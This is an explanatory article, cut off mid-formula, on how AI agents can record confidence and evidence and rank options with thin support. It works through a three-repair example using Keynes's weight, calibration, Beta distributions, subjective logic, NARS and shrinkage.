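# Epistemic-status tracking in AI decision systems: recording confidence and penalising poorly supported options

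## What does it mean for a decision system to track how well supported its beliefs are?

Decision-making software with epistemic-status tracking records how likely each of its beliefs is to be true, what evidence supports it and where that evidence came from. The software can use this record when it chooses, for example by marking down an option that rests on thin evidence or by declining to act. The idea has roots in probability theory and the psychology of self-monitoring. It became a practical matter once developers began to build agents on language models. These programs plan, run tools and keep a memory over many steps, so an early mistake can spoil every later step. Writers on some internet forums also put an "epistemic status" at the head of a post. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a definition of the phrase as a short disclaimer about the author's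 confidence and "what sorts of tests the thesis has passed".

Suppose a server has failed and an AI agent must choose one of three repairs. Repair A has worked 2 times out of 2. Repair B has worked 90 times out of 100. Nobody has tried repair C, but the agent asked a language model about it, and the reply was that C is "95% sure" to work.

| Repair | Evidence | Raw number | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
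| A | 2 successes in 2 trials | 100% | 1 |
| C | no trials, one language model's reply | 95% | 2 |
| B | 90 successes in 100 trials | 90% | 3 |

An agent that ranks by the raw numbers tries A first, then C, then B. That order looks wrong because it puts the repair with by far the longest record of working behind one that nobody has tried.

Two trials are very few. A repair that works only half the time will pass two trials in a row one time in four, but it will almost never succeed 90 times in 100. The percentages for A and B also come from counts of what happened on real servers, while C's comes from a piece of text. None of the percentages account for the consequences of a failed repair, or for whether the agent could try C somewhere harmless first.

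An epistemic status restores some of this information. A's entry might be "worked 2 of 2, from the agent's own log", and C's "no trials, one language model's reply". The source matters because, as *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out, an agent should treat its own observation differently from a report by another agent it has no reason to trust. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) builds a similar distinction into an agent's memory by labelling each claim as an observation, an attributed report or a hypothesis. The claim about C is an attributed report, and saving it to memory doesn't make it better supported.

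### How high a probability is, and how much lies behind it

Confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that a given answer or belief is correct. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that a probability reflects the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, but not how much relevant evidence there is in total, which determines what he called weight. In his example, one urn is known to hold black and white balls in equal numbers, and the proportions in a second urn are unknown. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but the weight is greater for the first.

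New evidence can therefore lower a probability while increasing its weight. If the agent tries A a third time and it fails, A's success rate drops from 100% to 67%, but that rate is now based on three tries instead of two.

Keynes held that a conclusion with more weight behind it is not "more likely to be right" than one with less, since each probability correctly describes what its own evidence supports. He also distinguished weight from the width of the range in which a quantity probably lies. More evidence usually narrows that range, but it can also widen it. Suppose an engineer discovers that all 100 trials of B ran on an older version of the server's software. The agent now knows more, but the plausible range for B on this server is wider.

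Keynes also thought that the weights of two arguments are certain to be comparable only when the arguments share a conclusion and the evidence for one includes all the evidence for the other and more. A and B do not meet that condition, because they are different repairs with separate logs. Treating 100 trials as weightier than 2 is a convention, probably a good one when the trials are alike, but Keynes's theory does not guarantee that the 100 trials carry more weight.

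Keynes thought it plausible that a decision should take account of weight as well as probability, but he found it hard to think of a clear example and doubted that this mattered much in practice. His doubt still seems fairly reasonable. If the agent replaces A's naive 100% with a more sensible estimate, that estimate already partly accounts for the thin evidence, and it is debatable whether the thinness should count against A a second time.

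Weight matters more obviously when the agent can gather more evidence. Keynes saw that the best action on slight knowledge is often to learn more, but he could find no principle for when to stop. Decision theory later supplied one, which is that more evidence is worth gathering if the expected improvement in the later decision outweighs the expense or delay of getting it. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies this rule to agents built on language models. Running C on a spare copy of the server is worthwhile if the expected gain from choosing better outweighs the harm from the delay. However, the rule can only rank the tests on the agent's list, and Liu and colleagues stress that an agent whose only tools are search and retrieval cannot choose to run an experiment.

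The statistician I. J. Good used "weight of evidence" differently from Keynes. He defined it as the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) examines his derivation. A failed trial of A adds weight in Keynes's sense, but in Good's sense it has negative weight for the hypothesis that A is reliable.

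*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises a worry that bears directly on C: a claim may have a high probability only because it had one before anyone looked at the evidence. One of the paper's measures is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability after the evidence to the probability before it. If repairs of C's general sort succeed 94% of the time anyway, and the model's reply raises the figure to 95%, the measure is about 0.01. If the starting point were 50%, it would be 0.64. The paper names this measure after Keynes, which is a little misleading because two relevant facts that cancel out leave it at zero, whereas Keynes would have counted both.

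### Which doubts more information can remove

Statisticians also distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and which more information would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and would remain. After a hundred trials, the agent knows B's success rate to within a few percentage points, so most of its remaining uncertainty about B is aleatoric, since roughly one run in ten fails. It hardly knows A's success rate, so it has much more epistemic uncertainty about A.

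The boundary depends on what the agent is able to model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is chance to most observers but would be partly predictable to someone who knew the coin's full physical state. Similarly, if B turns out to fail only when the disk is full, the agent can check the disk instead of treating failures as bad luck. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain that the right response depends on the source of the uncertainty. An agent has reason to ask the user what they meant when a request is ambiguous, and to look up a missing fact or hand the decision over. It cannot choose between these responses if it records uncertainty only as a single number.

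"More information" is itself vague, as Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows with a small construction. A hidden bit determines the answer to the question at hand, but all the training data come from a setting where the labels are coin flips unrelated to that bit. A million more examples leave the question exactly as open as before, and one observation from the other setting answers it. Whether a doubt is reducible thus depends on what kind of data the system can collect. Repair C is a loose real-world version. Asking the model again produces more text of the same kind, while a trial puts C in contact with an actual server. (Loose, because text about C presumably carries some information, and because one trial of an unreliable repair settles much less than one look at Young's hidden bit.)

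### How a language model comes to write "95% sure"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually by random sampling, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first and largest phase of training, developers adjust the model to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. Later they train it further on feedback, shifting it towards answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks.

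*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) splits the average prediction error from the first phase into the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, and the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. These true probabilities describe how often text occurs in a given context. A model that matched them exactly would write "this should fix it" as often as people do in the same contexts, which may differ from how often the repair works.

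The finished reply contains the chosen tokens but not their probabilities. Even a system that keeps those probabilities has to interpret them, because they attach to wording. Lin and colleagues note that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but two different token sequences. The model generated the "95%" in the reply about C the same way it generated the surrounding words. So a sentence about B supported by 100 log entries and a sentence about C supported by nothing can read equally well. When a model produces an unsupported sentence with no sign that support is missing, researchers often call it confabulation. "95% sure" is an example of stated confidence, the confidence that a model writes out in words or numbers. Stated confidence may still be informative, but the agent can't tell whether it is just by reading it.

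### Calibration and discrimination

The agent can check the model's earlier confidence figures against what turned out to be true. Confidence is calibrated when it matches frequency, so that 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are true. In symbols, Pr(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that the system uses. Calibration is a property of a long series of claims, so the 95% for C can't be calibrated or miscalibrated on its own.

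Suppose the model has given 95% to each of 200 earlier repairs, and 190 of them worked. Its calibration is perfect, but the figures don't help identify the ten that failed. They lack discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A system that always gives the same number does no better than chance on this measure. A model can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated, for example if it gave 99% to every repair that worked and 97% to every repair that failed, and half of them failed.

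Whether the agent needs calibration or only discrimination depends on what it is comparing. To compare the model's 95% for C with B's observed 90%, it needs the model's figures to be calibrated, because B's figure is a real frequency. To pick the most promising of ten untried repairs rated by the same model, it needs only discrimination. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) argues that a model that gives fewer right answers but accurately flags its errors is often more useful.

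### Estimating, recording and acting

Psychologists describe self-monitoring as a loop in which a person assesses their own thinking, for instance by noticing that they are unsure, and uses the assessment to decide what to do next, such as checking or asking for help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this loop of monitoring and control to agents. Software also needs to record the confidence estimate, because one component often makes it and another acts on it, perhaps days later. A decision system therefore has to estimate confidence, record it and act on it.

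The meteorologist Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, similarly distinguished whether a weather forecast matches what the forecaster believes, whether it matches the weather, and whether it benefits the people who make decisions with it.

An agent's estimate can be wrong even when it records the estimate correctly and uses a sound decision rule. Suppose repair C has a 40% chance of working, but the model puts it at 95%. The agent accurately stores the 95% and its source, applies a rule that would pick the best repair if the estimates were right, and runs C.

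Acting can fail when the estimate and the record are both sound, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) identifies this as the remaining problem for language models, which may have signals of their own reliability and still not use them to choose actions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested for it directly. Their prompts offered 1 point for a right answer, a penalty of λ points for a wrong one and 0 for abstention, that is, for declining to answer. With confidence *c*, answering is worth *c* − (1 − *c*)λ on average, so a model should answer only when *c* is at least λ/(1 + λ). Wang and colleagues raised the penalty as high as 100, where the threshold is 99%. The models almost never abstained. (The same rule shows how much hangs on the estimate. If a failed repair costs ten times what a success gains, the threshold is about 91%, and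 an agent that trusts the raw numbers would run the untried C and refuse to run B.)

When Wang and colleagues instead imposed the rule from outside, using each model's own stated confidence, scores rose for all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. They read this as evidence that the models had useful confidence and failed to act on it. That seems only partly right for this benchmark, because the models also estimated their confidence poorly. All ten still scored below the zero they would have got by always abstaining, and their stated confidence was often far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, with a typical gap of 84 points between confidence and accuracy. The experiment does separately show that the models' behaviour hardly changed as the stakes rose, at least in these models, which all date from 2025.

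*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence affects abstention in Google's Gemma 27B. When its instructions set no threshold, the model became more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence fell below 38.6%. In the scoring scheme of Wang and colleagues, that threshold would suit a penalty of only about 0.6 points for an error. The two results are compatible if models have a low threshold that barely changes with the penalty.

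Failures in recording confidence are harder to notice. Suppose the model had given a fair reply about repair C, saying that it might work, with perhaps a 60% chance, but that there were no reports of it on this version of the software. The agent's memory stores "Repair C fixes this fault." The next day another agent reads the entry, reasons correctly from it and runs C. Better reasoning would not have helped the second agent, because the doubt was not recorded anywhere it could look. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that two commercial memory products did much the same, turning hedged remarks into unqualified statements that agents then acted on.

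## In what form can a system record its confidence?

The memory entry "Repair C fixes this fault" had no field for doubt, so it gave the second agent no indication of how uncertain the claim was. A designer who adds such a field must decide what to record in it. A number is the obvious choice, and most of the theory is about which one or two numbers to use. Some early AI systems stored the reasons for a belief instead. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and doctors record an assessment of the evidence alongside the probability.

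### Recording repairs A, B and C in numbers

The simplest record is a single probability. A standard correction to the raw percentages, which goes back to Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the log before dividing. A then gets 3 out of 4, or 75%, B gets 91 out of 102, or 89%, and C gets 1 out of 2, or 50%. (This ignores the language model's reply about C, which needs separate treatment.)

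B already ranks first on these numbers, but the agent can't work out from them how far to move after a new result. This is the main objection to one-number records in Wang (2011), *Formalization of Evidence*. If A fails on its third try, its figure should drop from 75% to 60%. A repair with 74 successes in 98 trials also gets 75%, but one more failure should lower it only to 74%. An agent that stored "75%" and discarded the log can't tell which case applies.

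Statisticians usually solve this by storing a distribution over the unknown success rate *p*. The convenient choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to *p*^(α−1) × (1−*p*)^(β−1). If every rate seemed equally plausible at the start, α is the number of successes plus one and β is the number of failures plus one, so each new result adds one to α or β. A's record is Beta(3, 1) and B's is Beta(91, 11), and their averages, α/(α+β), are Laplace's 75% and 89%. The spread of each distribution shows how uncertain the rate is. A's true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 29% and 99%, and B's between 83% and 94%. Together, the two distributions give a 29% probability that A is the better repair.

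The Beta range assumes that every rate is equally plausible at the start, though, and for C the range comes entirely from that assumption. The statistician Peter Walley preferred to start from a set of assumptions and report the lowest and highest probability that results. For *m* successes in *n* trials, *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Wang, 2001) gives Walley's interval as *m*/(*n*+*s*) to (*m*+*s*)/(*n*+*s*), where *s* sets how much the starting assumptions weigh. With *s* = 1, A gets 67% to 100%, and C gets 0% to 100%, which reflects that nothing is known about it. B gets 89.1% to 90.1%, which is much narrower than its Beta range because Walley's interval only covers the disagreement between starting assumptions, and 100 trials nearly remove that disagreement. An agent that read the interval as a margin of error would be badly overconfident about B.

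Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, divide a total mass of 1 among "works", "fails" and "works or fails". The last share represents ignorance, since it is committed to neither outcome. Subjective logic builds on belief functions. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to neural networks, defines an opinion by belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which sum to 1, plus a base rate *a*, the probability before any evidence. With *r* successes and *f* failures, the usual conversion is *b* = *r*/(*r*+*f*+*W*), *d* = *f*/(*r*+*f*+*W*) and *u* = *W*/(*r*+*f*+*W*). The constant *W*, commonly 2, controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks with evidence. The overall probability is *b* + *a* × *u*.

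C gets what *CUBICS* (2026) calls a vacuous opinion, with all the mass on uncertainty. Opinions also distinguish Keynes's two urns, since the known urn has *b* = *d* = 0.5 and no uncertainty, while the unknown urn has *u* = 1. If repairs like C succeed 94% of the time, that base rate gives C a probability of 94%, while *u* = 1 still shows that there is no evidence about C itself.

Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS records a different pair of numbers, frequency and "confidence". Wang designed NARS on the assumption that it will never have enough knowledge or computing time, so it has to stay open to revision. If *w* is the amount of evidence about a statement and *w*⁺ is the favourable part, the statement's frequency is *w*⁺/*w* and its confidence is *w*/(*w*+*k*), where *k* is a constant, normally 1. This confidence measures the amount of evidence, not the probability of being right. With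 *k* = 1, it is the fraction of the total that the current evidence will make up after one more observation. A has a confidence of 2/3 because its two trials will make up two thirds of its log after a third.

| Form of record | A (2 of 2) | B (90 of 100) | C (no trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 75% | 89% | 50% |
| Beta distribution | Beta(3, 1), 29% to 99% | Beta(91, 11), 83% to 94% | Beta(1, 1), 2.5% to 97.5% |
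| Walley's interval, *s* = 1 | 67% to 100% | 89.1% to 90.1% | 0% to 100% |
| Opinion (*b*, *d*, *u*), *W* = 2 | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.10, 0.02 | 0, 0, 1 |
| NARS pair, *k* = 1 | frequency 1, confidence 0.67 | frequency 0.90, confidence 0.99 | no frequency, confidence 0 |

Apart from the single probability, these records are more alike than the rival theories make them seem, because anyone who knows the constants can recover the number of successes and trials from each. Wang points out that his system's interval form has the same formula as Walley's. If *k* equals *W*, NARS confidence is one minus the uncertainty of an opinion. Wang calls *k* a "personality parameter" and thinks it has no best value.

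The numbers mean different things in different theories. A Beta distribution describes beliefs about a true success rate. Wang doesn't assume that a true rate exists, because an open system can't know whether a frequency will ever settle. For him, high confidence means only that new evidence will hardly change the frequency. The theories also combine evidence differently, and the false confidence theorem gives some statisticians a technical reason to prefer belief functions to ordinary probabilities. For an agent with a log of similar trials, though, the choice of form probably matters less than whether the agent keeps two numbers or one.

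### Entering a language model's reply

None of these forms has an obvious way to record "95% sure", because the reply about C is not a trial. Wang (2012), in a book on the logic behind NARS, suggests reading the precision of a number as a sign of the evidence behind it, so that 0.6 means "between 0.55 and 0.65" and 0.60 means "between 0.595 and 0.605". This is reasonable for people who round honestly. Applied to the reply about C, it gives an interval from 0.945 to 0.955, which Wang's conversion formulas turn into 94.5 successes in 99 trials. C, an untried repair, would then have almost as much recorded evidence as B, and a higher frequency.

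*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) sets out a more cautious method from subjective logic. The agent holds one opinion about the source and another about the claim, and it discounts the second by the first. Suppose the agent's opinion of the model's reliability is 0.4 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.5 uncertainty, and the model's reply is represented as 0.95 belief and 0.05 disbelief in C. After discounting, belief in C is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, disbelief is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the remaining 0.60 is uncertainty. With a base rate of one half, C's probability is 68%. Distrust of the source adds to the uncertainty and doesn't count as evidence against C, which seems right for a source that is unreliable but doesn't tend to say the opposite of the truth. The agent still needs a basis for its opinion of the model, presumably how the model's earlier claims turned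 out.

### Certainty factors

MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred rules from physicians to identify bacterial infections and suggest antibiotics. Its designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, thought doctors could not supply the many probabilities that a full statistical model needed. So they gave each rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 (the evidence refutes the conclusion) to +1 (the evidence proves it).

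When two rules applied to the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their factors *x* and *y*. If both were positive, the result was *x* + *y* − *xy*, so 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. If both were negative, it was *x* + *y* + *xy*. For factors of opposite sign, later versions divided *x* + *y* by 1 minus the smaller absolute value, so 0.6 and −0.2 gave 0.5.

In 1986 David Heckerman showed that MYCIN's rule for combining certainty factors depends on independence assumptions, which its designers had avoided stating. Let λ be the ratio behind Good's weight of evidence, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Heckerman showed that the original definition of a certainty factor contradicted the combination rule, and that the contradiction disappears if the factor is 1 − 1/λ when λ is at least 1, and λ − 1 otherwise. For two positive factors *x* and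 *y*, multiplying the ratios gives 1 − 1/(λ₁λ₂) = 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*, which is MYCIN's rule. The other two cases work out the same way. Multiplying the ratios is only correct when the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both if the conclusion is true and if it is false.

A certainty factor records how far evidence moves a belief. For each repair, we can compare the hypothesis that it works 90% of the time with the alternative that it works half the time. A's two successes are 3.24 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second (0.81/0.25), which gives A a factor of 0.69. B's factor is almost exactly 1, and C's is 0. But a repair with equally strong evidence for and against it also gets 0, so a certainty factor, unlike an opinion, can't distinguish conflicting evidence from ignorance.

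### Keeping the reasons

Suppose again that all 100 trials of B turn out to have used an older version of the server's software. The agent can't work out what to do next from any of the numerical records, because none of them includes B's dependence on the version. Truth maintenance systems stored such dependencies. In Jon Doyle's 1979 design, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *PACMI*, each belief carries its justifications and a label, "in" or "out". When a justification fails, the system follows the stored links and relabels every belief that has lost its support. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, so that a program can reason about several situations side by side. "B works 90% of the time here" would carry the label "the log is accurate, and this server runs the logged version".

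An agent that loses its grounds for a belief should drop the belief without adopting the opposite one. Logicians call this contraction, as *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) explains. The agent should stop believing that B works 90% of the time on this server, but it has not learned that B fails.

Following links between statements takes little computation once they have been recorded. In *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which checks whether the statements in a conversation still have support, withdrawing a premise requires no call to a language model and takes time proportional to the size of the stored network. Finding the links takes more computation. In *TRACE* (2026), one component proposes pairs of statements in which the later might invalidate the earlier, and a second checks each pair against the original observations, because two statements can share a topic without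 one invalidating the other.

PACMI applies truth maintenance to the memory of language-model agents, with four labels instead of two: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 invented cases with three questions each. In a typical case, a hotel sells out, and the agent has to notice that an earlier recommendation is no longer valid. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, and the best rival system made 29. Most of this gain came from a separate check on whether a question assumes an outdated fact, not from truth maintenance. When the experimenters turned off the step that passes invalidity from one memory to the next, errors rose only to 11, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The experimenters also supplied the links between memories, so the test is little evidence of how an agent would do if it had to work them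 out itself.

A comparison system that let a language model overwrite old memories answered 42% of the questions about the past correctly, because the old facts were gone. PACMI kept the old facts under a new label and answered all of these questions correctly.

### Separate scales for probability and evidence

Experts who advise governments and doctors also need to separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is, and most do it in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives its authors two scales. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and an author picks one by judging the evidence and how far experts and studies agree. In its guidance, the panel warns readers not to interpret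 confidence terms as probabilities.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the US standard for intelligence analysis, also separates likelihood from confidence. Its likelihood terms have numerical ranges, and its confidence levels depend on the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the subject. It forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The two schemes define their likelihood terms differently, so an event with a 60% chance is "likely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's scheme.

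Medicine's scheme, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), has the most explicit rules for reaching a rating. A panel rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, separately from the size of the treatment's effect. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. The panel then lowers the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished, or indirectness, meaning that the studies covered different patients or treatments from the ones in question. It can raise the rating for a few reasons, such as a very large effect. The panel judges how strongly to recommend the treatment separately from both certainty and effect size.

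B's problem after the engineer's discovery is indirectness. Its record is still Beta(91, 11), because counting treats trials on the old software the same as trials on the new. A GRADE-style entry would keep the 90% but rate the evidence lower. It would also rate A's evidence lower, for imprecision. C would have no trials to rate, only a claim.

The drawback of these scales is that they have no formula for how far a third trial of A should move its rating, and two careful panels can disagree. An agent that updates thousands of entries a day can't convene a panel for each, so it would need either a language model to make the judgements or fixed rules to replace them.

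### Record formats for AI agents

Recent proposals for agents mostly put several of these ideas into one entry. In *CALM* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a memory has content, supporting evidence, a source, a time, the circumstances in which it applies, a reliability weight and a state. C's entry might read "C fixes this fault; one language model's reply; yesterday; this server; low weight; candidate". Strong contrary evidence caps a memory's validity score at 0.15 but doesn't delete the memory, and age alone never makes a memory stale. On 500 questions about long chat histories, CALM scored 79.6% with one answering model, against 68.8% for the best rival. With the other two models, it tied with the best rival or led by less than half a point. The benefit of the elaborate record therefore depends heavily on the answering model.

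*MedTRACE* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar record in medical diagnosis. The system stores each finding with its origin, its location in the patient's data, its type and its quality, and classifies it as supporting a diagnosis, contradicting it or neither. Without this evidence memory, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.8%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6.5 to 8.3 points. The experiment removed the whole memory, so it can't show whether the benefit came from the labels or just from having the findings stored.

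In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) describes a record for organisations that take advice from an AI system. It has separate fields for the probabilities that follow from the evidence, the confidence the system reports, and the system's reliability on past cases. With these kept separate, a system should gain little extra influence merely by sounding more certain. Dixon tested the scheme on simulated data and a replay of market history, not in a working organisation.

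Simpler records are common too. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) gives each memory a confidence of high, medium or low and a note on where it applies. *MERMAID* (2026), a fact-checking system, saves evidence with the time and the search query that found it. *CivicBench* (2026) describes a ledger for agents that analyse public data. Every claim in the ledger can be traced to a tool's output, and the agent can still see unresolved conflicts when it reasons later.

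Other proposals are only designs. *MARC* (c4tz, 2026), a pseudonymous draft that never became an internet standard, specifies a record in more detail than most. The record has separate scores for five sources of doubt: an ambiguous request, missing evidence, limited capability, conflicting evidence and a safety constraint. It also has a field for what the confidence refers to, because confidence that an answer is right differs from confidence that answering was the right action. C's entry would list missing evidence as the main doubt and a search for evidence as the remedy. It would have no standard field to show that the only support was a language model's reply, because the draft leaves the recording of origins to other systems.

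Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, would calculate confidence from components such as data quality, freshness, trust in the provider and the results of checks. They leave the formula to a later document, but choosing it is the hard part, because averaging the components could wrongly give a fresh report from an untrustworthy source the same score as an old report from a good one. Wright (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, proposes storing each belief with its justification, origin and history of changes, anchored in a blockchain so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. This would protect entries from undetected changes, but it wouldn't ensure that they were true when written.

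### Two sources that copy one report

Suppose the agent searches the web for repair C and finds two pages that each list 6 successes in 6 trials. Both results come from the same engineer's report, but the agent doesn't notice and counts 12 successes in 12 trials.

| Record | One report of 6 in 6 | The same report counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution, average | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| Beta distribution, bottom of the 95% range | 59% | 75% |
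| Subjective logic, uncertainty (trials added) | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Belief function, uncommitted mass (Dempster's rule) | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| NARS confidence | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Single probability (odds multiplied) | 87.5% | 98.0% |

C's Beta average is just below B's 89% when its results are counted once. Counting the same results twice puts C ahead of B, although nobody has run another trial, and counting them ten times would raise C's average to 98%.

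The inflation is worst in the last row. An agent that stores single probabilities and starts from even odds treats each page as 7 to 1 evidence that C fixes the fault, and multiplies the odds to get 49 to 1. MYCIN's rule does the same calculation in different units. Dempster's rule also inflates confidence, because it multiplies the uncommitted masses, which shrinks them fast. Temple University's course notes, *Artificial General Intelligence*, describe Dempster's rule as a form of conjunction and NARS's way of combining evidence as a form of averaging. Averaging reduces the inflation but does not prevent it.

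All of these methods require independent evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) defines opinions in subjective logic as independent when their sources of evidence don't overlap. To check this, the agent needs to know where the evidence came from, because 12 separate successes and 6 successes counted twice produce the same entry.

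NARS keeps such a trail. *PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that every input gets a unique number, every conclusion carries the numbers of the inputs behind it, and the system does not combine two statements whose lists of numbers overlap. This stops it from counting one input twice through two chains of reasoning. Wang's original rule is to keep whichever of the overlapping statements has more evidence. The check wouldn't catch the two web pages, though, because they arrive as two inputs with two numbers. The lists also have a maximum length, so a long enough chain of reasoning can lose the record of a shared origin.

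De Kleer's labels would work if somebody had traced both pages back to the engineer. Both pages would then support C under the single assumption "the engineer's report is accurate", so the second page would add nothing to C's label. If the report turned out to be false, neither page would support C.

When the agent can't trace the origins, it can use a combination rule that ignores repetition, such as the cautious rule for belief functions. Under this rule, combining an opinion with a copy of itself leaves the opinion unchanged, so C's uncommitted mass would stay at 0.25. However, two engineers who really had each run six trials would count as little more than one.

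Real sources are often only partly independent, such as two engineers who tested C on servers with the same configuration. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a formula for how many independent measurements are equivalent to *n* measurements with normally distributed errors and a correlation of ρ between each pair: *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. Two sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.33 independent sources, and no matter how many sources with that correlation the agent finds, they count as fewer than two.

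Shao and colleagues tested language models on small puzzles in which two sources each issue three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Any single report is right 65% of the time. For an agent that starts from even odds, three agreeing reports from one source alone justify a probability of 86% if the reports err independently and 65% if they are copies. At dependence levels of 0.3 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the correct probabilities are 74% and 69%. The researchers then told the models to count each source only once, a common remedy for double counting.

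The instruction was correct only when the reports were copies. When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 puzzles, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 of the 744, and its answers improved. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies, with the switch somewhere between dependence levels of 0.3 and 0.6. A field that marks two sources only as "same" or "different" is therefore too coarse for partly dependent sources. The puzzles stated how dependent the reports were, but an agent reading two web pages about repair C would have to estimate this itself.

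## How can low confidence lower an option's score?

After carefully recording each repair, the agent still has to turn the records into a ranking. Most rules for this score an option with little evidence below its raw success rate. A few leave the success rate unchanged and require the agent to hold back from acting when it is too low. All of them use the log as recorded, so if the agent has counted one engineer's report twice, the mistake carries over into the score.

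### Moving an estimate towards an average

Shrinkage mixes an option's own record with a prior average, and the average gets more weight when the record is short. For *s* successes in *n* trials, a prior average *m* and a constant *k*, the score is

(*s* + *km*)/(*n* + *k*) = [*n*/(*n* + *k*)] × (*s*/*n*) + [*k*/(*n* + *k*)] × *m*

The constant *k* is the number of trials the prior average counts for. Laplace's correction sets *m* to one half and *k* to 2. It is also called a uniform prior because it treats every success rate as equally plausible at the start. A's own record then gets half the weight and B's gets 98%, so A drops to 0.75 and B only to 0.89. C has no record, so it gets the prior average, 0.50.

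Shrinkage lowers a score only if the prior average is below the option's own record. Suppose that repairs of this kind succeed 94% of the time, and the agent uses that figure for *m* instead of one half. A then scores 0.97, C 0.94 and B 0.90, which is the order of the raw numbers again. This order may be correct, because if nearly every such repair works, B's 90% is slightly below average and an untried repair may well be the better choice. But an agent can't rely on shrinkage to keep untested options at the bottom of the list.

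The reasoning system NARS chooses between statements with different amounts of evidence by calculating an expectation, *e* = *c*(*f* − ½) + ½, from each statement's frequency *f* and NARS confidence *c*. With *k* = 1, A's expectation is 0.83 and B's is 0.90. C has no frequency, but its confidence is zero, so its expectation is 0.50.

This is shrinkage in another notation. NARS defines *f* as *w*⁺/*w* and *c* as *w*/(*w* + *k*), where *w* is the amount of evidence and *w*⁺ the favourable part. So *cf* = *w*⁺/(*w* + *k*), and (1 − *c*)/2 = (*k*/2)/(*w* + *k*). Adding the two gives

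*e* = (*w*⁺ + *k*/2)/(*w* + *k*)

which is the shrinkage formula with *m* = ½. Setting *k* to 2 gives Laplace's scores exactly. Pei Wang notes the resemblance to older formulas of this type.

He describes a system with a larger *k* as more prudent, and here the choice of *k* can change the ranking. If *k* is below about 0.51, A's two successes put it ahead of B. The rule also raises the scores of repairs with bad records. A repair that has failed both times it was tried scores 0.17, while one that has failed all 100 times scores 0.005. Scoring the first higher is reasonable if the agent must pick one of them, since two failures are weak evidence that a repair is hopeless.

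### Scoring by the bottom of a range

A more cautious agent can score each option by a lower bound, the bottom of the range in which its true success rate plausibly lies. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, popularised this for websites that rank items by users' votes. His example is almost the same as the choice between A and B: an item with 2 positive votes out of 2 beats one with 100 out of 101 if the site sorts by average. He recommended sorting by the bottom of an interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. With *f* for the observed success rate, the bound is

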